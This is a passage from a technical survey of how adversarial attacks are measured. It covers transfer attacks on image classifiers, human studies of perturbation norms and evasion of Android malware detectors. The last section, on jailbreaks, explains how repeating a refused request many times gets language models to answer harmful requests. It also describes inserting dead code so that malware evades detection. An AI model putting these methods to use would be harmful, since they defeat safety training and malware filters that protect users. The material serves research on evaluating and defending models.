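| Fixed budget of 4 | 4.0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Of the three attacks, the minimum-norm attack measures the surrogate's robustness best, but it transfers worst because it stops at the surrogate's boundary, when each input is only halfway to the target's boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore used attacks that apply the full perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

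When an evaluator reports the L2 distance from a minimum-norm attack next to the transfer rate from a fixed-budget attack, the two figures come from different attackers, and neither attacker achieves both. Evaluators should report a transfer rate with the distances of the examples that transferred, which in the table are two to four times the smallest distances.

### Surrogates that differ only in their starting weights

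*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) found that surrogates seldom agree on which adversarial examples will succeed, even when they differ only in their starting weights. A single surrogate therefore gives an attacker a poor guide to which examples will fool an unknown target.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that researchers have exaggerated the threat, because a failed attempt may have serious consequences for a real attacker. If a success gains the attacker G and a failure loses C, an attack with transfer rate p is worthwhile only when p × G exceeds (1 − p) × C. At a rate of 40%, the loss from a failure must be less than two thirds of the gain from a success. An attacker would have much better odds if they could pick out the examples that will transfer, but Katzir and Elovici argue that this is practically impossible without access to the target.

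The argument is convincing for an attacker who gets one try at a face scanner. It is weak for an attacker who mails out thousands of malicious files. The average rate is what matters to that attacker, who loses almost nothing when a filter stops most of the files.

### Over a hundred attacks under the same rules

Most of the recent evidence on average transfer rates concerns image classifiers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than one hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, whose transfer experiments illustrated the definitions of transfer rate, are a different team.) The targets are five defences and eight ordinary classifiers. The ordinary classifiers are four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn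 how the patches relate. Most attacks use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. All the tests use the same 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

Transfer rates depend heavily on the target model, and sharing a broad type of architecture with the surrogate does not guarantee transfer. ATA, an attack designed for transformers, used the transformer ViT as its surrogate. It fooled VGG-16, an old convolutional network, 87.0% of the time, but Swin, another transformer, only 8.4% of the time.

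Success on the surrogate also predicts transfer poorly. I-FGSM, which takes ten small steps along the sign of the gradient, fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images and the other twelve models on an average of 21.7%. FGSM, which takes a single large step, fooled the surrogate on only 49.2% but the others on an average of 28.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of I-FGSM to overfitting, which fits the account by Demontis and colleagues. L2 distance may also contribute, because FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full 16/255, for a total distance of about 24, whereas the ten steps of I-FGSM can partly cancel out. The benchmark does not report L2 distances, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

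The benchmark's listed averages include the surrogate itself, which inflates them, especially for attacks on several surrogates at once. The basic ensemble attack, which uses four convolutional networks together, has a listed average of 66.8%, but it averages 52.2% on the nine models outside the ensemble. This is still much higher than the 27.7% average on the same nine models for MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM with momentum, using ResNet-50 alone. In the targeted test, the basic ensemble attack has a listed average of 26.2%, but if it used the same four surrogates, its average on the other nine models was 0.3%.

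Wang, Ge and colleagues also found several practices that make published comparisons unfair:

- Weak baselines. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, an older method, 10 have a lower average than it does.
- Comparisons between categories. Some papers compare an attack that transforms the input image with attacks that only change how the gradient is used. The two kinds can be combined, and attacks of the first kind often transfer better anyway, so beating the second kind proves little.
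- Old model weights. A widely used software library has released new weights for its ResNet models that are harder to fool.
- Images that nobody could send. Several studies test adversarial examples stored as floating-point numbers. Saving one as an ordinary image file rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, which may undo part of the attack.
- Unreported computing costs. Many recent attacks compute gradients on many altered copies of each image, so they do far more work per step than the attacks they beat.

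The paper describes Everywhere, an attack designed for targeted transfer, as the best of its group on nearly all models. The figures do not support this comparison, since Everywhere averages 41.3% and L2T, an untargeted method adapted for the same test, averages 56.6%.

Differences in model weights may also explain why two studies report very different rates for the same attack. In the benchmark, MEF examples built on a ResNet-50 fooled Swin 88.3% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same budget, kind of surrogate and attack library, but MEF fooled their Swin-B only 43.8% of the time. They counted only images that every model had classified correctly, which explains some of the gap. Ordinary errors on these images are too rare to explain most of it, so the two papers probably used different versions of the networks.

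### Errors that came before the attack

One of the five defences in the benchmark is an adversarially trained network. Most untargeted attacks, weak or strong, succeed against it 40% to 50% of the time, while almost all the targeted attacks succeed 0.0% to 0.3% of the time. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that almost any attack can make the network misclassify inputs, but almost none can make it predict a class the attacker chose.

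The benchmark reports the overall rate, which includes errors that the network would have made without an attack. The network comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which introduced a form of adversarial training that needs little compute. The paper lists two ImageNet versions trained this way. The one trained at a budget of 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 60.9%, and the one trained at 4/255 has 55.5%, so they get 39.1% and 44.5% of images wrong before any attack.

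The benchmark does not state which version it used. The higher error rate is hard to reconcile with its results, because it would mean the network made fewer mistakes under many attacks than under none. If the lower rate applies, about 39 of the 40 percentage points were present before any attack. The figure for the benchmark's own 1,000 images could differ somewhat, but the lowest error rate under any untargeted attack was 38.4%, which suggests a floor at about that level.

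The last column of the next table is roughly the share of correctly classified images that became misclassified under attack, assuming that 39.1% of images were misclassified before the attack and stayed misclassified after it.

| Attack | Listed success rate | Points above 39.1% | Share of correct images spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 0.6 | 1% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 1.5 | 2% |
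| MEF | 47.6% | 8.5 | 14% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 21.8 | 36% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 31.7 | 52% |

The small values are very uncertain, since an error of one point in the baseline would more than double the 1% for I-FGSM. The large values are less so. After the correction, DRA, which retrains the surrogate before attacking it, causes about half of the images to be misclassified, while I-FGSM has almost no effect. The listed rates make DRA look less than twice as effective as I-FGSM.

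Uncorrected rates can also mislead a reader who compares targets. Under I-FGSM, the listed rate is 7.5% for the undefended ViT and 39.7% for the adversarially trained network, so the defence appears to increase errors fivefold. The adversarially trained network does make more mistakes, which matters to an operator who expects only weak attacks, but the difference has nothing to do with transfer. Under MEF, the order reverses, with 68.4% for ViT and 47.6% for the adversarially trained network.

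Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem, because an ordinary mistake is rarely the class that the attacker chose. The rates near zero therefore reflect real resistance to targeted transfer from these surrogates. The one exception is OPS, which has a targeted rate of 45.2% against the adversarially trained network. Its targeted rate against each of the five defences is also higher than against any of the seven ordinary classifiers other than the surrogate, which would be very strange if the figures were correct. The five figures look more like rates of any error than rates of the chosen one, and they need checking before being relied on.

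### Matching the surrogate to the target

The benchmark's ResNet-50 surrogate is undefended, as is usual in such tests. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) examined how this choice affects the results. They used 181 classifiers, 18 of them as surrogates, and nine attacks, including AutoAttack as a transfer attack. The L∞ budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the increase in error rate over the rate without an attack, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

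| Data set | Targets | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Transfer attacks work best when the surrogate matches the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised error by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. Tests that use only undefended surrogates therefore greatly overstate how well defences resist transfer attacks.

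For ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues give a factor of 2.15. They derive it from a game in which the attacker chooses an attack and a surrogate, while the defender sometimes deploys an undefended model to be less predictable. Comparing the added errors for defended targets directly gives about 2.2. Both factors exclude errors made without an attack. Total error rates, which include them, rise from 16.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.0% to about 36% on ImageNet. Even with a matching surrogate, the defended models are far harder to fool than the undefended ones.

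Fenaux and colleagues conclude that the robustness of a defended surrogate hardly matters for transfer. They compared ten surrogates, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and found correlations of −0.5 to 0.5 between robustness and transfer, depending on the attack. Ten surrogates are too few to support that conclusion, because a measured correlation of 0.5 among ten points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

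*Defense That Attacks* (2025) seems to find the opposite for undefended targets. In experiments with 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, adversarially trained surrogates produced examples that transferred better than those from standard surrogates. The paper therefore recommends that evaluations of robust models also measure how useful they are to attackers as surrogates.

The perturbation budget may explain part of the disagreement. At 16/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that plain PGD examples built on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for those built on an ordinary ResNet-50. At the smaller ImageNet budget of 4/255, Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks built on defended surrogates transferred much worse to undefended targets. A robust surrogate is insensitive to many faint patterns, so an attack on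 it has to alter features that matter to most networks, and that probably takes a larger change.

The result also depends on which ordinary surrogate is used for comparison. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues generated OPS examples on an ordinary ConvNeXt-B instead of an ordinary ResNet-50, the average transfer rate rose from 71.9% to 95.5%. An experiment that compares one robust surrogate with one ordinary surrogate can therefore produce either ranking.

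The label "defended surrogate" can be misleading. LGV, one of the nine attacks in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, continues to train the surrogate with a high learning rate before attacking it. It added 46 to 90 points of error on undefended targets when it used defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, far more than any other attack. The researchers suspect that the extra training removes much of the surrogate's robustness, which would mean that LGV attacks from a nearly undefended model.

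### Stricter controls

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, exaggerates how much models share weaknesses. Their main test lowers the perturbation budget to 4/255. This change alone cut the best average transfer rate from an ordinary ResNet-50 by four fifths. They add targeted attacks at 16/255 and count only inputs that every model classifies correctly before the attack. They also test transfer between a robust and an ordinary network with the same architecture, to separate the effect of architecture from that of robust training.

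The controls also change which attacks look useful. Among four robust classifiers at 4/255, PGD transferred 5.8% of the time on average and OPS 5.9%, although only OPS was designed to transfer. At 16/255, OPS transferred 48.5% of the time and PGD 37.2%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take the similar rates at 4/255 as evidence that robust classifiers share weaknesses that a simple attack can find. They support this with maps that mark whether the loss rises, falls or barely changes as each colour value increases. The maps of robust classifiers resemble each other, while those of ordinary classifiers are almost unrelated. This resemblance is a coarser form of the alignment that Demontis and colleagues described.

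Their conclusion that breaching one defence exposes the whole family is too strong for these classifiers, because the 5.8% transfer rate is only about a fifth of the success rate of direct PGD attacks on the same four networks. The evidence is stronger for purifiers, which try to clean an image before passing it to a classifier. Some blur or compress the image, and others add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks at 4/255.

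| Target purifier | PGD that ignores the purifier | Built through an averaging filter | Built through a small diffusion purifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 100% (direct attack) | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The third attack, which uses a diffusion purifier with three cleaning steps as its surrogate, succeeds against DiffPure on almost two thirds of the images. The first two almost always fail, so an evaluator who tried only those would have concluded that DiffPure stops nearly all adversarial images. Across all eight purifiers, the average success rate rises from 16% when the attack leaves out the purifier to 79% when it uses the small diffusion model as its surrogate.

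These purifier results are less general than they look because the surrogate and the target share a ResNet-50 classifier behind the purifier, so the attacker lacks only the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier does not make transfer inevitable, as the poor results from the averaging filter show. They are right, but an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse than 79%.

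The results may also include errors that DiffPure made before the attack. The paper lists its clean accuracy as 95.2%, so the images weren't limited to ones that every system classified correctly. If the attacks used the same images, 4.8 of the 6.0 points in the PGD column are ordinary errors. Correcting for these errors makes little difference to the 63.6%.

### What a low transfer rate shows about a defence

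Every example that transfers is an adversarial example for the target, so a high transfer rate, after subtracting ordinary errors, proves that the target is weak at that perturbation budget. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the target is robust, because the surrogate or the attack may have been poor, or the attack may have run for too few steps. Robust accuracy measured with transferred examples is an upper bound on the true value, and usually a looser one than a direct attack gives.

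The adversarially trained network in the benchmark shows how loose the bound can be. In tests by Wong, Rice and Kolter, the version trained at 2/255 misclassified 56.6% of ImageNet images under a direct PGD attack at that budget. Most of the transferred attacks in the benchmark had a budget of 16/255, eight times as large, but left the error rate at 40% to 50%. The two tests used different images and possibly different versions of the network, but the gap is too wide for the transfer results to be read as a measure of robustness at 16/255.

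A low transfer rate is evidence only about the combination of surrogate, attack and budget tested. If none of n examples transfers, the true rate for that combination is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 images. Testing more images lowers this limit but doesn't extend it to other surrogates. The evaluator has to test those too, and should include models with the same defence as the target, because an informed attacker would choose them.

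Attacking the target directly on the same images can show whether transferred attacks fail because the target is robust or because the surrogate is a poor match. If the direct attack succeeds, the defence protects only against attackers who cannot obtain the model or a better surrogate.

The value of such protection depends on what the defender can keep secret. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that learning whether the target is defended lets an attacker add at most about one percentage point of error with any of their attacks, so hiding the existence of a defence helps very little. It helps more to hide the weights. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues at 4/255, PGD fooled a robust ResNet-50 about 7% of the time when the attack was computed on each of three other robust classifiers, and 32.2% of the time when it was computed on the ResNet-50 itself.

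## Studies of whether a small distance means a small change

The distance between an altered input and its original matters only as a proxy. For images, it stands for whether people notice the change and whether they would still give the picture the same label. For malware, it stands for the work of disguising a program without breaking it.

People may overlook a change to an image even when the measured distance is large, so a limit on distance can exclude attacks that would go unnoticed. A change with a small distance may also alter what the image shows, in which case the evaluator counts a correct answer as an error.

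### Large distances that people overlook

A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person, but almost every pixel has a new value. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows two CIFAR-10 images that earlier researchers had rotated and shifted until a network misclassified them. The L2 distance between each image and its original is at least 15.8, more than 30 times the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks hardened against L∞ attacks still fail on small rotations and shifts.

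Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a change to an image has to be before people notice it. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened a change step by step until the picture looked noticeably different. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks. For the macaw, the median participant noticed a change made by PGD at an L2 distance of 1,049, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. When the change instead moved every colour value the same amount towards the middle of its range, which slightly lowers the contrast, the median was 4,402. An L2 limit low enough to keep PGD changes invisible would therefore exclude many invisible contrast changes.

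Choosing a different Lp norm would not solve the problem. Two of the changes to the cat picture altered 288 red values each, one at random places and the other around the eyes. At any given number of steps, the two changes have the same size in every Lp norm, because these norms don't depend on where the changed pixels are. But the median participant noticed the change around the eyes after 37 steps and the scattered one after 62. Participants could go back to the original at any time, so someone who sees only the altered picture would probably notice less.

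Attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ greatly in how visible they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16/255. All 40 were altered, but participants had to pick exactly half as visibly altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from another. Because the number of picks was fixed, these percentages rank the attacks but don't show how many images people would spot unprompted.

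Some attacks drop the norm limit and recolour parts of an image or redraw it with an image generator. Earlier papers described such changes as imperceptible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 participants, each of whom rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a scale from −2 to +2. An attack passed if the data showed that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differed by no more than 0.2, and none did. Failing this test does not prove that people can see the changes, because an attack would also fail in a study with too few participants, but even the best attack had a measured gap much wider than 0.2. All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which probably required larger changes than an ordinary network would have.

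An attack can also succeed with obvious changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people correctly identified more than 93% of pictures overlaid with geometric masks of a kind that fools image classifiers. If nobody inspects the pictures, an attacker can use such masks freely, and all that matters is whether the original label is still correct.

### Small distances that change the label

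Sharif and colleagues tested whether a change within the usual limits can alter what people see. Each of 399 participants sorted 25 pictures into ten classes. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same distance to fool people as well. The table shows how often each group gave the original label.

| Limit on the change | Pictures | Participants | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
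| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ distance of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 experiment gave the clearest result. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, and participants were confident in their wrong answers (4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5). In the other two experiments, confidence was only about 3, so many of those pictures had probably become hard to recognise rather than come to look like something else.

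The L2 and L∞ limits are also large. The L2 limit of 6 is 12 times RobustBench's L2 budget, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times its L∞ budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people within lower limits.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the standard L∞ budget of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack on their best CIFAR-10 network, which had 73.71% robust accuracy, and collected the 2,629 test images it got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images and rated their own confidence as high or low. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

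In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. The network's answer is arguably correct for these images because the attack changed what they show. The other invalid images no longer show any object clearly.

If people would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The attack accounts for only part of the 9.5-point shortfall. The three people tested were right on about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images, which the paper describes as 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. They therefore misclassified about 11% of the unaltered versions if the 25% means percentage points, or about 15% if it means a proportion. Errors at those rates would account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points. The estimate is rough because only three people took part, all from the research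 team.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. They checked only images that the network got wrong, so removing some of them could only raise the score. AutoAttack also alters the images differently for each network, so people would have to check every network's images separately for a fair comparison. An earlier experiment that they cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The correction may therefore be larger for better networks, in which case leaving it out would understate their lead.

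### People as a standard for classifiers

If people label altered images better than classifiers do, human accuracy could serve as a target for classifiers. In *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, Šircelj and Skočaj drew security evaluation curves for five image classifiers under four attacks and compared the classifiers with people in a survey. Their poster summarizes the result as "Humans win!" but doesn't give the number of participants or their accuracy.

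Comparisons of people and classifiers on adversarial images favour people, because the attacker built the images to fool the classifier and people face only a transferred attack. Bartoldson and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, which do not show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks place class boundaries where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, for example with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two classes, giving ten judgements per picture. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, close to chance.

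The four classifiers had to match participants' choices about 50% of the time on average, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches the participant's choice on every picture. The experiment shows only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their classifications matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between participants. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The pictures were not slightly altered photographs, so these results do not contradict the networks' robust accuracy at 4/255. They suggest that robust accuracy measured close to natural images is a poor predictor of how a network classifies pictures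 further from them.

### From altered features to a working program

A malicious program has to run to do damage, but nobody has to look at it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the programs themselves, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a detector derives from them. Evaluators usually measure distance in feature space, but *Tarallo* (2025), which presents an attack on detectors that analyse sequences of API calls, notes that some points in that space correspond to no working program.

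L2 distance also ignores the direction of a change. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *REPLICANT* that adding a yes-or-no feature and removing one both count as 1, although only removal is likely to break the malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, it must look plausible to an analyst, and the edits must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code.

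Meeting these requirements usually changes other features. An attacker who adds one API call, for example, may also have to supply parameters and import other code, which the detector may count too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional features side-effect features, and they can help or hinder the attack.

In the toy malware detector, adding destroyicon and waitmessage lowered the score from 5 to 1.5, below the threshold of 2.5. Suppose destroyicon needs a library that the detector also counts.

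| Weight of the library | Added calls | Score | L2 distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not counted | Both | 1.5 | 1.41 | Evades |
| +1 | Both | 2.5 | 1.73 | Detected |
| −1 | destroyicon only | 2 | 1.41 | Evades |

With a weight of +1, the attack works in feature space but fails when implemented as a program. With a weight of −1, adding one call is enough, although the L2 distance is the same as for the original two-call attack.

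Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists, provided that the rules for changing features allow everything a real edit can do. A feature-space attack can exist without a real one. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that a given malicious program may have no working variant that evades the detector. An attack success rate measured on feature values alone is therefore too high if some of those values belong to no working program. Newer attacks such as *PhantomCall* (2026) avoid this problem by editing the executable itself.

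### What the changes cost an attacker

A norm can also make an attack look harder than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the detector DREBIN and its hardened version, SecSVM, with full knowledge of both. They inserted code fragments from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the new code never runs.

The attack evaded both detectors with every app the insertion software could process. It had to change more features to evade SecSVM, but one inserted code fragment can add many features at once. General statistics of the altered apps differed little between the two detectors. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how much SecSVM's hardening protects it.

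The hardened classifier, SecSVM, also detected fewer malicious apps than DREBIN before the attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN detected 5,330 and SecSVM 4,108, although the two may have had different false positive rates. The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the insertion software crashed. The researchers checked that the altered apps still ran on an emulator, but not that every part of them worked. They relied on the design of the attack to preserve the malicious behaviour.

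Gmail's malware detection depends partly on a neural network that identifies file types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that changing a few bytes of a file can fool this network. L2 distance makes little sense as a measure of such changes, because byte values are codes. Changing a byte from 1 to 255 adds 127 times as much distance as changing it from 1 to 3, but both are single edits.

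The effort an attack takes also depends on which edits the attacker has available. McFadden and colleagues separate this set of edits from the strategy for choosing among them, because a new attack may seem to have a better strategy when it only has better edits to choose from. They gave every attack they compared the same set of code fragments. Adversarial training against their own attack reduced the success rate of two white-box attacks to below 17%, but it protected less well when the attacker gained fragments that the defender had not used in training. Robust accuracy under a given number of edits therefore applies only to the set of edits used to measure it.

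### The case for keeping norms

Norm-based tests are still useful. A classifier that changes its answer when no colour value changes by more than 1/255 has a fault, regardless of how it handles rotated pictures. Robustness to tiny changes is necessary for robustness in general, and testing it requires no human participants. The test assumes only that changes within the budget do not change the correct label.

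The human studies support the assumption that a small distance means a small change, at least for small budgets. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), participants could not tell altered photographs of faces from the originals at a budget of 4/255, and picked out the altered one 60.8% of the time at 8/255. Even at 8/255 on tiny CIFAR-10 images, 1,902 of the 2,629 errors that Bartoldson and colleagues examined were on valid images, meaning those whose correct label had not changed. Their network, then the most robust known at that budget, failed on 19% of the test set through these errors alone.

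The assumption matters more for comparisons between strong networks. Invalid images made up about 7% of that test set, so the number of images the attack made unrecognisable could explain a gap of one or two points between two networks, but not a gap of 20 points.

An image classifier's failure under a tiny change is real, whereas a malware detector's failure in feature space shows only that an attack may be possible until someone builds a working program with the changed features. If the detector withstands every feature change that a real edit could cause, however, no real attack exists, by a theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues. Withstanding changes up to some L2 distance does not guarantee this, since an easy edit may exceed that distance.

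### What the replacements lose

For images, the usual alternative is a distance designed to match human perception. One such measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares patterns of brightness and contrast and gives identical pictures a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated version of it, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals. When they added noise to one of those two pictures, the SSIM between the noisy copy and its original was 0.77, so by this measure the picture of the other animal was closer to the original than the noisy copy was.

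LPIPS, a distance based on how a neural network responds to two images, does better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how easily people noticed the changes from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. A high correlation across attacks does not guarantee that LPIPS accurately predicts how noticeable the change to a single image is. Sen and colleagues also tested distances based on neural networks and found that no measure they tried fully matched the point at which people notice a change.

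Perceptual distances are also harder to compare across papers. LPIPS values depend on the network used to compute them, and no formula converts them into L2 distances. appliedAI's *perceptual metrics*, an online overview, notes that the amount of change is not a direct way to compare attacks limited by an Lp norm with other attacks. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at L∞ budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It warns that a low value shows that the measured distortion is small but does not prove that people can't see the change.

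Asking people directly avoids this problem but costs more. Fazlija and colleagues estimate about £215 for a study of one attack. GPT-4o could rate nearly 3,000 altered pictures for about $4.90, but it consistently flagged those from only four of the six attacks. Results from different studies are also hard to combine, because they depend on what people are asked to do. People who compare an altered picture with the original notice more than people who see only the altered one, and people who only have to name the object may ignore changes that they can see.

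*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* plots each attack's success rate against how often people correctly identified the altered image. The graph resembles a security evaluation curve with visibility on the horizontal axis, so a norm-based attack and a recolouring attack can be plotted on the same graph. Adding a new attack requires a new study with people.

For malware, evaluators can count edits instead of features. This is closer to what an attacker does, but a fragment of an app and a single API call are edits of different sizes, so two curves are comparable only if both attackers had the same edits available. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) approaches the problem from the defender's side by designing the features with attacks in mind.

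The time, money or queries an attack takes are the most direct measure of an attacker's effort, but also the least stable. The insertion times reported by Pierazzi and colleagues come from a server with 48 virtual processors and 290 GB of memory, and better software would shorten them. They also leave out the work of collecting the fragments beforehand, which may be most of the effort of disguising a single program but hardly matters when spread over thousands.

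## Measurements on language models

Tests of language models mostly measure an attacker's effort directly instead of by distance. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and some add a filter, which is a separate classifier that checks requests or replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

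Perturbation distance means little for text, because adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. An attacker also has no reason to stay close to the original wording. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compares attacks under a limit on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. Other studies do not limit the text and instead measure the number of attempts, the number of queries to the target or the computing power used.

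For language models, the attack success rate replaces the detection rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate is usually the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A judge, either a person or a program, decides which replies count as successes.

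### Success after k attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

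| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Success rates can be compared only at the same number of attempts, k. A paper that allows 100 attempts would report 63% for the weaker attack, while a paper that allows one attempt would report 10% for the stronger attack.

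Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in a well-known study, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack generated 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded, whereas the older attack generated only one response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

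Repeating an unaltered request many times is also a strong baseline. One study sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with highly random sampling, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. But an attack that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain repetitions, and the earlier study compared its attacks with only one unaltered attempt.

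Some evaluations, such as *The Great Pretender* (2026), count a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, whereas the usual rule requires just one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k succeed with probability p^k. For p = 90% and ten attempts, this is 35%, compared with practically 100% under the usual rule.

### Unequal requests and dependent attempts

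The formula applies to a single request. Requests in a test collection differ in difficulty, so putting their average success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer. The three collections below have the same average success rate for one attempt.

| 100 requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All succeed 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10 succeed 10% of the time, 90 never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
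| 1 always succeeds, 99 never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, differences between requests can only lower the success rate after several attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this to explain why the average over many requests often improves slowly, following a power law, even though the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k for each request. This happens when enough requests have success probabilities very close to zero. For example, if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so 10% remain after nine attempts. If every request had a probability of 50%, only 0.2% would remain.

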